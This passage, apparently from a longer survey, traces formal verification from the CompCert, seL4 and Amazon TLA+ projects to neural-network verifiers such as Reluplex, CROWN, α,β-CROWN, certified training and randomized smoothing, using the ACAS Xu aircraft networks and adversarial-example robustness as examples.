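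*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports an unusually good test of Leroy's correctness theorem for CompCert. Over three years, a tool called Csmith, which generates random, valid C programs, exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's mistranslations came from an early stage that Leroy had not yet proved correct. In the verified middle of the compiler, about six processor-years of testing found none of the errors that were common in the other compilers.

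One problem lay in the specification. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because its formal description of the PowerPC did not mention the limit. (The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so no wrong code ran.)

Testing also improved the other compilers. Their developers fixed the bugs that Csmith found, and in July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million of its tests overnight on the widely used LLVM compiler without a failure. This is an example of Hoare's process, which does not rule out bugs that the kind of program Csmith generates cannot trigger.

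### The seL4 kernel and its upkeep

In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that the code of an operating-system kernel meets its specification, a goal the Orange Book had left as speculation. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues describe the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could use.

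That comes to two to four lines of C per working day, about the same as the estimate for the Gypsy proof tool in the 1980s, although the new proof was much stronger because it covered everything the kernel does. The team made the code easier to verify by first writing a prototype in Haskell, a language closer to mathematics, avoiding several features of C, and allowing interrupts only at a few chosen points. The proof still assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct.

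Klein and colleagues report that local optimisations to the seL4 kernel took little effort to re-prove. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Adding interrupts and memory management for ARM processors took one and a half to two person-years of new proof work. A new kind of access right, which the kernel created and deleted on the fly, affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. Re-proving took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort. De Millo and colleagues were right that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its consequences, since the proof effort in seL4 depended on how many invariants the edit disturbed.

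Proofs for new hardware took years to arrive. The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel covered one generation of 32-bit ARM processors. A proof for 64-bit x86 chips, the kind in most PCs and servers, followed only around 2018, and one for the newer RISC-V design in 2020. By then a multicore version had been in use for some years without a proof. The original proof assumes that the kernel does one thing at a time, but on a multicore chip two cores can run kernel code at once. By the measure used here, the lag for seL4's first platform was close to zero, because the team designed the kernel and the proof together. The lag for 64-bit x86 was years, even though the kernel's interface had changed little.

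### Designs at Amazon, drones at DARPA

Hoare had advised researchers to look for timing errors, which can escape tests for years and then cause failures costing millions. Amazon's cloud division began looking for such errors in 2011. Its storage and database services run on many machines that may fail at any moment, and an unlucky order of failures can lose a customer's data. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), by Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, describes how engineers wrote their designs in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language. A program called a model checker then explored every possible order of events in a small version of the system.

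In the design of Amazon's DynamoDB database, the TLA+ model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the flaw. The formal designs were hundreds of lines long, far smaller than the services they described. Engineers learned enough TLA+ in two to three weeks to get useful results, and by early 2014 seven Amazon teams had used it.

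Amazon checked models of its designs, not the code itself. Newcombe and colleagues say they do not know whether the code matches the design, and the checker covers only versions of the design small enough for it to explore. Because the model described only the design, programmers could rewrite the code freely, and engineers revisited the model only when the design changed.

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012, dealt with attackers who deliberately look for rare errors. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards recount in *The HACMS Program* (2017) that professional attackers took over an ordinary small quadcopter at the start. The researchers then rebuilt its software with verified components and code generated from restricted languages. After eighteen months, the attackers had six weeks and the full source code but found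 no way to break in.

The programme went on to Boeing's Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Nobody could have proved all of its software correct, so the engineers ran the software on seL4 and confined unverified parts, such as the camera software, to separate compartments. The attackers started with full control of one compartment and could crash it, but could not reach the flight controls. The proof had to cover only the isolation between compartments, and the engineers could update the camera software without changing the proof.

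### What had to hold still

These projects applied formal methods to code and circuits that were still changing. Intel's circuits changed every day, and its verifiers reran the proofs. The projects needed a stable statement of what to prove, such as the meaning of an instruction or the rules for a lock, and a way to repeat the proof with little effort or avoid repeating it. Retraining alone therefore does not put neural networks beyond the reach of formal methods. An image classifier is harder to verify because its proofs take longer to rerun relative to its size, and because of the property gap.

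Most of the verified properties were narrow. Astrée can show that a flight-control program never divides by zero, but not that the aircraft climbs when the pilot pulls back. seL4 is the main exception, and few projects followed it because of its cost per line. Intel and Airbus funded verification partly because the stakes were high, but Digital's VAX kernel shows that high stakes are not enough when customers will not pay for assurance.

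Writing code with verification in mind made a large difference at Airbus and for seL4, but Intel verified its execution units without designing them that way. Kaivola and colleagues describe circuit designs optimised so heavily that they were "almost wrong", and say that proof seldom influenced how designers worked. However, execution units are self-contained pipelines that suit symbolic simulation, and Intel had ten years of experience with them.

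The approach worked less well on a second Airbus project, where the code did not suit the tool. The Astrée researchers built a new analyser, AstréeA, to prove that another large avionics program had no run-time errors. The customer, the kind of property and the stakes were much the same, but this program ran several tasks side by side that could interrupt one another. After four years AstréeA could analyse all 1.6 million lines, "albeit with many alarms", the French research funding agency ANR reported in *INS*. The original Astrée had taken two years to reach zero alarms on the A340 software. The new program was also twelve times as long, so size may account for part of the difference, but the researchers' plan for removing the alarms focused on how the tasks interact.

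Even a verification tool that suits the software it checks needs people to maintain it. In its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, Microsoft withdrew Static Driver Verifier from its 2024 driver kit in favour of CodeQL, which searches code for patterns that programmers describe in queries. CodeQL could not read the verifier's rules, and Microsoft had not yet ported them. Few developers in the discussion of the announcement objected. One wrote that Microsoft had neglected the verifier so long that it now missed serious errors it had once caught.

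## The first neural network verifiers, 2010–2017

By 2010 Microsoft was checking Windows drivers with SLAM, and Airbus was checking flight-control code with Astrée. That year *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Pulina and Tacchella in Genoa, applied the ideas behind both tools to a neural network. As far as they knew, nobody had formally verified one before.

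### A robot arm and three hidden neurons

The network predicted the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis, in metres, from the angles of the arm's six joints. It had a single hidden layer of three neurons and 25 parameters in total. Pulina and Tacchella trained it in under a second on 141 simulated positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace. They counted it as safe if no allowed combination of angles could make it predict a position outside that range.

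The hidden neurons used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. No algorithm can settle every question about formulas that contain such curves, so Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so over a stretch of width p it rises by at most p/4, and a box of that height contains it. A solver called HySAT then searched for values within the boxes that gave an output outside the limits. If there were none, the real network was safe, because the boxes contained the real curve. If HySAT found some, the tool ran the real network on a matching input to check whether it also broke the limits. If it didn't, the tool made the boxes narrower and tried again, much as SLAM does when it finds an impossible path through a driver.

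The network was accurate by ordinary standards, with a typical error of 2.4 centimetres. The verifier still found joint angles for which the network predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre. The tightest limit the verifier could prove was 0.575 metres, 64 percent wider than the requirement, and proving it took about six seconds.

The number of boxes held the method back. For a network with three neurons and an easy limit of 0.65 metres, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with boxes of width 0.5, 30 seconds with boxes a tenth as wide, and almost 27 hours with boxes a hundredth as wide.

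Pulina and Tacchella also tried to repair the network. They added the false alarms to the training examples and retrained, which brought the provable limit down to 0.45 metres. When they took the correct positions for those examples from the robot simulator, the limit fell to 0.355 metres. But in some cases, after they added a single example and retrained, the verifier could no longer prove a limit it had proved before.

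The field stayed small for years. When a blogger searched the software verification literature for research on verifying neural networks, the first relevant paper they found was the one from Genoa, by then six years old (*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, 2016).

### Adversarial examples supply a property

The robot arm had an obvious requirement, which was that its position in metres stay within the safe range. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that image classifiers had no such specification.

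A substitute came from an unexpected failure. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would alter a network's answer. The search minimised the size of the change, multiplied by a constant, plus a measure of how far the network was from giving a chosen wrong answer, and it reliably succeeded. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that on some collections of photographs the altered picture looked identical to the original. A picture that fooled one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data.

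Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. They were surprising because people had assumed that a network that could classify new photographs would give two nearly identical ones the same label.

Local robustness means that a classifier has no adversarial examples within a set distance of a given image. Stating the property takes only a labelled image and that distance, so it suits any classifier, including one whose real task nobody can specify. It also rules out a failure that people had already observed.

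Engineers usually measured a network's robustness by attacking it and counting the successful attacks, so the result depended on the choice of attack. A proof that no adversarial example exists would not. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) retrained a classifier of handwritten digits on the adversarial examples that Szegedy's search had found. The retrained network was more robust than the original when measured with the same search, but not when measured with a more precise one.

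Bastani and colleagues could not prove that a picture had no adversarial examples nearby. To keep the calculation manageable, they searched only the region around the picture in which every ReLU keeps the state it has for the picture itself, so they would miss an adversarial example just outside that region.

Huang and colleagues worked through the network layer by layer, trying to cover the whole neighbourhood of a picture with a finite set of steps and checking the network's answer after each step. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that their method runs on VGG16, a photograph classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. If the method's results counted as sound certificates, the lag for large image classifiers would have been only about two years.

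Whether Huang and colleagues' method counts as verification depends on what happens between the steps it checks. Colour values are whole numbers, so steps of one unit skip no pictures, but Huang and colleagues concede that exploring a whole region this way is impractical. With larger steps, their guarantee needs the assumption that any change in the network's answer partway through a step also shows at one of its ends. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object to this assumption in *Reluplex*, and I see no good reply. Their solver, also called Reluplex, covers every point in the region.

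### Two cases for every ReLU

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it turns a negative input into zero. Both rules are linear, so once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method can usually decide quickly whether such a set has a solution.

Take a network with two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

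The claim to prove is that f never exceeds 1. Bound propagation puts each ReLU's output between 0 and 1 and adds the two ranges, which gives only f ≤ 2. The calculation loses the fact that x and −x cannot both be positive. Splitting into cases recovers it:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so f = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so f = −x, which is at most 1.

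This proves the claim. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but both can be active or both inactive only at x = 0, where f is 0.

Each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations. With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. Many will be impossible, but a solver that goes through the list still has to check each one.

Reluplex delays splitting each ReLU into its two cases. It treats the ReLU's input and output as separate variables and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. It first satisfies the linear equations, then corrects the violations one ReLU at a time. It splits a ReLU only after correcting it five times.

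Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same two-ReLU network, asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs' outputs, so Reluplex also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That no longer matches the first ReLU's input, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input is then −0.5, for which its output of 0 is correct. All the constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found x = 0.5 without splitting on either ReLU.

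To prove that f ≤ 1, the solver would instead look for an x that makes f larger than 1. No such x exists, so the repairs would never succeed and the solver would have to split. Proving a property therefore tends to take more splitting than finding a counterexample.

Two other techniques reduce the number of splits. Reluplex tightens the range of each variable, and if the range shows that a ReLU's input can't be negative, it fixes that ReLU as active for good. On the aircraft networks described below, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The solver also traces each contradiction to the choice that caused it. If it has made eight nested choices and the fifth caused the contradiction, it discards the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their alternatives.

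Earlier verifiers had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the aircraft networks, with a four-hour limit. Two of the solvers solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Gurobi was quick unless it had to split a problem into cases, when it always ran out of time. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

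Reluplex is sound in theory, but its implementation uses rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. The program measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness, so the proofs Reluplex produced in 2017 are, strictly speaking, slightly short of certificates.

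### Why the problem is NP-complete

No collection of shortcuts is likely to make verification fast for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether any allowed input produces a given kind of output is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, from scheduling to logic puzzles. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

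The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must be true, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that all the clauses hold. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and give each clause a small piece of network:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

If a, b and c are all 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the result is exactly 1, because the ReLU cuts off anything below zero. For a condition of the form "a is false", the network uses 1 − a in place of a. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. The sum can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that always decided quickly whether the sum can reach that number would solve every such puzzle quickly.

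The published proof contained errors. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added a component meant to allow only values close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it rules out nothing. Their replacement, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), is the example network f with its input shifted by a half, and it equals ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also filled a gap in the argument that solutions are easy to check, since Katz and colleagues had not shown that a solution could be written in a reasonable number of digits. With these repairs, the theorem holds. The correction followed the process De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had described, in which other researchers read a proof, find its mistakes and fix them.

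Sälzer and Lange went on to show that the problem remains as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three different values. Limiting the number of ReLUs does make it easier, because for any fixed number of them the time needed to solve the problem grows only moderately with the size of everything else.

All of this concerns the worst case. Finding out how long a proof takes for a particular trained network requires an experiment, and Katz and colleagues had a good one available.

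### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, the system behind the field's oldest benchmark, gives an unmanned aircraft turning advice when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers had built it as a table that matched sensor readings to advice, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for an aircraft's certified computers. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote *Reluplex*, had worked on replacing the table with neural networks, which needed less than 3 megabytes.

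There were 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network had five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network scored five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the advisory with the lowest score was chosen. Each network had six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

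Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties as ranges for the inputs and conditions on the scores. One property covers head-on encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. In these encounters, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The property does not cover an intruder 1,400 feet away.

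| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
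| Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
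| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The 35 refutations in the second row came from a fault in the property. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided this was acceptable. The refutation after "weak left" came from a real defect in the network. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Retraining would invalidate the two proofs about intruders straight ahead that Reluplex had completed for that network.

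Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs to one of the networks. Running time depended heavily on the size of the region. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness within a distance of 0.01 in six seconds, but took four hours for a distance of 0.1. They then tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing the outputs of two side-by-side copies of a network, but succeeded only on small networks.

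Few networks are as well suited to proof as this one was. It had only a few inputs, all of them physical quantities. Its weights would stay fixed once it was on board an aircraft, so a proof that took two days could remain useful for years. The network was meant to replace a table, and because that table showed what the network should do, the researchers could tell that one refutation was a defect.

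Even so, the proofs covered only the advice, not whether an aircraft following it would avoid a collision. Other researchers had analysed that question for a related table-based system, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches.

The lag for these networks was about a year at most, subject to the reservation about rounding. Julian, Kochenderfer and others had published the idea of replacing the table in 2016, and *Reluplex* appeared in February 2017. As with seL4, some of the same people worked on both the design and the proof. VGG16, already more than two years old by then, had about 10,000 times as many parameters as one of the aircraft networks.

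### The summer of 2017

Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex at a verification conference in Heidelberg in late July 2017. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier verifiers could, and it had found a defect in a prototype that engineers hoped to fly. The researchers knew that its running time could grow exponentially in the worst case, but programs for solving logic puzzles have the same worst case and often do well in practice. They planned to improve how the solver chose its splits, make its arithmetic trustworthy, and support other piecewise-linear layers, such as max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values.

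In June 2017, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, had released *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. It described a system for translating English into German and French that did better than earlier systems and took less time to train. The largest version had about 213 million parameters. The team hoped to try the design on images, audio and video. The transformer's attention layers multiply computed values by one another, so they are not built from linear pieces. They fell outside what Katz and colleagues planned to support, and there was no particular reason to include them at the time.

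## Faster bounds and larger image classifiers, 2018–2021

Reluplex needed hours to answer some questions about a network with 300 ReLUs, and even a modest image classifier has tens of thousands. By 2018 several research groups had given up on exact answers and turned to bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for each neuron. The method is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never proves a false property but may fail to prove a true one. Its running time per image does not grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and the main difficulty is keeping the ranges narrow.

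### Intervals

The cheapest version of bound propagation gives every value in the network its own interval. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre c and a radius r. For a linear layer y = Wx + b, the new centres and radii are

c′ = Wc + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

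Interval bounds are too wide because the rule drops minus signs. In the small example network, with y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂, intervals gave z a range of −4 to 4, but the true range is −2 to 2. The rule replaces the −1 in front of x₂ with 1, so the two x₂ terms no longer cancel.

These losses multiply with depth. Suppose a deeper network repeats the step, so each layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs. Every two layers turn x₁ and x₂ into 2x₁ and 2x₂, which doubles the true range, but the intervals grow fourfold. After ten layers the true range is −32 to 32, while the interval is −1,024 to 1,024. After twenty layers the interval is 1,024 times too wide.

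Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured something similar in trained networks that read handwritten digits. They made a tighter verifier use intervals for some of the inner layers, which moved the bounds on the scores by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by hundreds is too loose to prove that one score is higher than another.

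### Straight lines around a ReLU

A verifier can preserve the cancellation by keeping formulas instead of intervals. Substituting the formulas for y₁ and y₂ leaves z = 2x₁, which gives the true range. This works because every step is linear, and a ReLU interrupts the substitution because it is nonlinear.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, got past the ReLU by enclosing it between two straight lines. Suppose the input y of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

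a·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, l and u. The lower line passes through zero and may have any slope a from 0 to 1. The verifier, CROWN, sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. If the input y cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range, so bounding it adds no error.

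CROWN starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces each value by a line in terms of the layer before, until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line wherever a ReLU enters with a positive weight and the lower line wherever the weight is negative. (It finds l and u for each ReLU by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.)

The two-ReLU network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, shows the benefit. Intervals prove only that f is at most 2, and the proof that f is at most 1 took two cases. Both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so their upper lines are ½(x + 1) and ½(−x + 1). These lines add up to 1, which proves that f is at most 1 without splitting into cases.

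DeepPoly, a verifier from ETH Zurich, uses the same kind of bounds. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) group it with CROWN because both let the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. Several earlier methods required the two slopes to be equal.

CROWN took about 50 seconds per image on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 ReLUs. It could also handle smoothly curved functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which Reluplex could not, though these took about 20 percent longer. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, which is steep but much slower than exponential growth.

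CROWN produced bounds for that network quickly, but they were almost useless. The network had been trained in the normal way to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, the same size as the truck photograph. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues could certify an average distance of 0.0011, which is less than a third of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Real pictures have whole-number colour steps, so a certificate of that size covers no picture except the original. It also rules out only one randomly chosen wrong answer.

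### The convex relaxation barrier

The obvious next step was to find better lines, and Salman and colleagues worked out how much they could help. For inputs between l and u, the smallest convex region (one with no dents) that contains a ReLU's graph is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). CROWN keeps the triangle's upper edge but only one line below it. An ideal verifier would use the full triangle for every ReLU at once, which a linear-programming solver can do, but slowly. Salman and colleagues proved that a family of verifiers, including CROWN and DeepPoly, can never give tighter bounds than this ideal verifier. They then computed the ideal verifier's bounds on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

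One of their test networks classified handwritten digits with only 200 ReLUs in two layers. They trained it on adversarial examples and let each pixel change by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. Attacks fooled the network on 16 percent of the test images. An exact solver, given an hour for each problem, proved that such changes could fool it on at most 34 percent. The fast relaxation could only prove an upper limit of 71 percent, and the ideal relaxation lowered this to 62. The ideal relaxation therefore closed about 10 of the 37 points between the fast method and the exact solver.

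The triangle loses information near the kink. A ReLU outputs 0 when its input is 0, but with l = −1 and u = 1 the triangle allows any output from 0 to ½. The relaxation also treats each ReLU separately, so it can allow the worst-case error at every ReLU at once, a combination that may be impossible in the real network.

The convex relaxation barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU on its own, after the weighted inputs have been summed into a single number. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU together, and reports a fast verifier that beats the strongest one the barrier permits. Splitting into cases also avoids the barrier, since a ReLU whose state is fixed is a straight line and needs no triangle relaxation.

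### Optimised slopes and splitting on graphics processors

The verifier that has dominated the field since 2021, α,β-CROWN, improves the lines and splits into cases as well.

The α part concerns the lower slope, which CROWN sets by a fixed rule. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2, for x between −1 and 1

The function g(x) is half the absolute value of x, so it is never negative. Bounding the ReLU below by a line of slope a gives g(x) ≥ (a − ½)x. CROWN's rule picks a = 1, which proves only that g is at least −½. A slope of ½ gives the exact bound, 0. α-CROWN improves the slopes of these lower lines for all ReLUs in many small steps, much as training adjusts weights. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time.

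When the best slopes are not enough, the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case. In the active case, the ReLU's input y is at least 0. This constraint is hard to use in bound propagation, which ends with a formula in the network's inputs, because y is an intermediate value. Earlier tools solved a linear program for every case. β-CROWN instead subtracts β·y from the function it is bounding, where β is any nonnegative number. Since y is at least 0 in this case, the subtraction cannot increase the function, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the original function.

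Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on x over the range −1 to 1, in the case where x is at least 0. Without the β term, the bound is −1. With β = 1, the function becomes x − x, so the bound rises to 0, the true minimum for that case. The verifier tunes β and the slopes together.

All of this consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly, so the software can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in a single pass instead of working through them one at a time. α,β-CROWN won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, and again in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Its underlying library derives the bounds automatically for any network made of operations it supports, which later included attention.

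Fast hardware only delays the point at which splitting runs out of time. Splitting also uses a lot of memory, because the verifier stores separate slopes for the ReLUs in each open case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that these slopes, rather than the network's weights, filled the graphics processor's memory during splitting.

### Training networks to be provable

Researchers could also change the network to make it easier to verify. Engineers already used adversarial training, which searches for adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This makes attacks harder but doesn't prove that none will succeed. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that the network still classified correctly after a 200-step attack, repeated from ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify it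 as a 2.

Certified training uses the bounds to train the network. For each training picture, the software computes an interval for every class's score, then combines the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible scores for all the others. It penalises the network if this worst case would give a wrong answer, in addition to the usual penalty for mistakes on the unaltered picture. Gowal and colleagues started with ε at zero and raised it slowly, which they found necessary for training to work.

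Training adjusts the network until even crude intervals are tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where every colour value may move by up to eight steps, intervals alone were enough to prove that the network could misclassify at most 68.4 percent of the test pictures. An exact solver, which needs far more computation, reduced this only to 68.0 percent. The certified accuracy, meaning the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust, was therefore 32 percent, up from a previous best of 22 percent.

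Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after shrinking the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. They used a wide residual network, a design introduced in 2016, with 1.8 million hidden units, 6,000 times as many as one of the aircraft networks. They certified 6 percent of the test photographs against changes of one colour step. The network's ordinary accuracy was 16 percent, compared with 51 percent for a network trained normally. The lag for this design was about two and a half years, but the certificates applied to shrunken photographs and to a network too inaccurate for practical use.

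Eight years of further work on CIFAR-10 have brought only modest gains at 8/255. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the main methods:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training, retuned | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| Best ReLU network (2026) | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet (2022), a specialised design without ReLUs | 54.8% | 40.4% |
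| Adversarially trained network | 73.6% | about 0% |

Retuning the 2018 method accounts for about three of the four percentage points that ReLU networks have gained since then. SortNet, whose design limits how much a change to the input can change the scores, still has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison. Certification is easier for smaller input changes. At 2/255, retuned interval training certifies 56 percent of the pictures, and the method of Melis and colleagues certifies 65 percent, with an ordinary accuracy of 79 percent.

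Networks trained with linear relaxations have consistently done worse than networks trained with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. One explanation is that the tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes training harder. The leading methods now combine intervals with adversarial examples. Their training loss is no longer a guaranteed bound, so soundness depends entirely on verifying the trained network, which Melis and colleagues did with α,β-CROWN.

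The method trains two networks of the same design and size. The first, the teacher, learns only from adversarial examples. The second, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's answers and to keep its intervals narrow. A strong set of attacks failed on 42 percent of the test pictures for the teacher and 37 percent for the student. The verifier proved the student robust on 36 percent of the whole test set, but it could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten pictures, with 1,000 seconds for each.

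The two networks are the same size, so the difference must come from their weights. For the student, the share of pictures the verifier proved robust is less than one percentage point below the share the attacks failed to break, so a perfect verifier would add almost nothing. But certified training lowers accuracy. The student classifies 20 percentage points fewer of the unaltered pictures correctly than its teacher, which is already less accurate than ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers because it was trained for robustness (ordinary ones get well over 90 percent right). Certified training therefore does little to close the gap between verifiers and the models in use, because it produces different models that are easier to verify but less accurate.

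### Certifying a vote instead of a network

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, not its internals. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on them, and returns the most common answer. Other researchers had proposed the method in 2018 with weaker guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible guarantee.

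To certify a photograph of a truck, the procedure takes four steps:

1. Make 100 noisy copies by adding to each colour value a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Run the network on all of them and note the most common answer, here "truck".
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the network labels "truck".
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit p on the probability that the network answers "truck" under this noise. The calculation allows a 0.1 percent chance that the true probability is lower.
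4. If p is more than ½, certify that the vote stays "truck" for every picture within a distance R of the photograph. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. (The general formula is R = ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower limit for the winning class and p_B an upper limit for the runner-up. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives the shorter one.) Take σ = 0.25, which is noise of about 64 colour steps, and suppose that p is 97.7 percent. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so R is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

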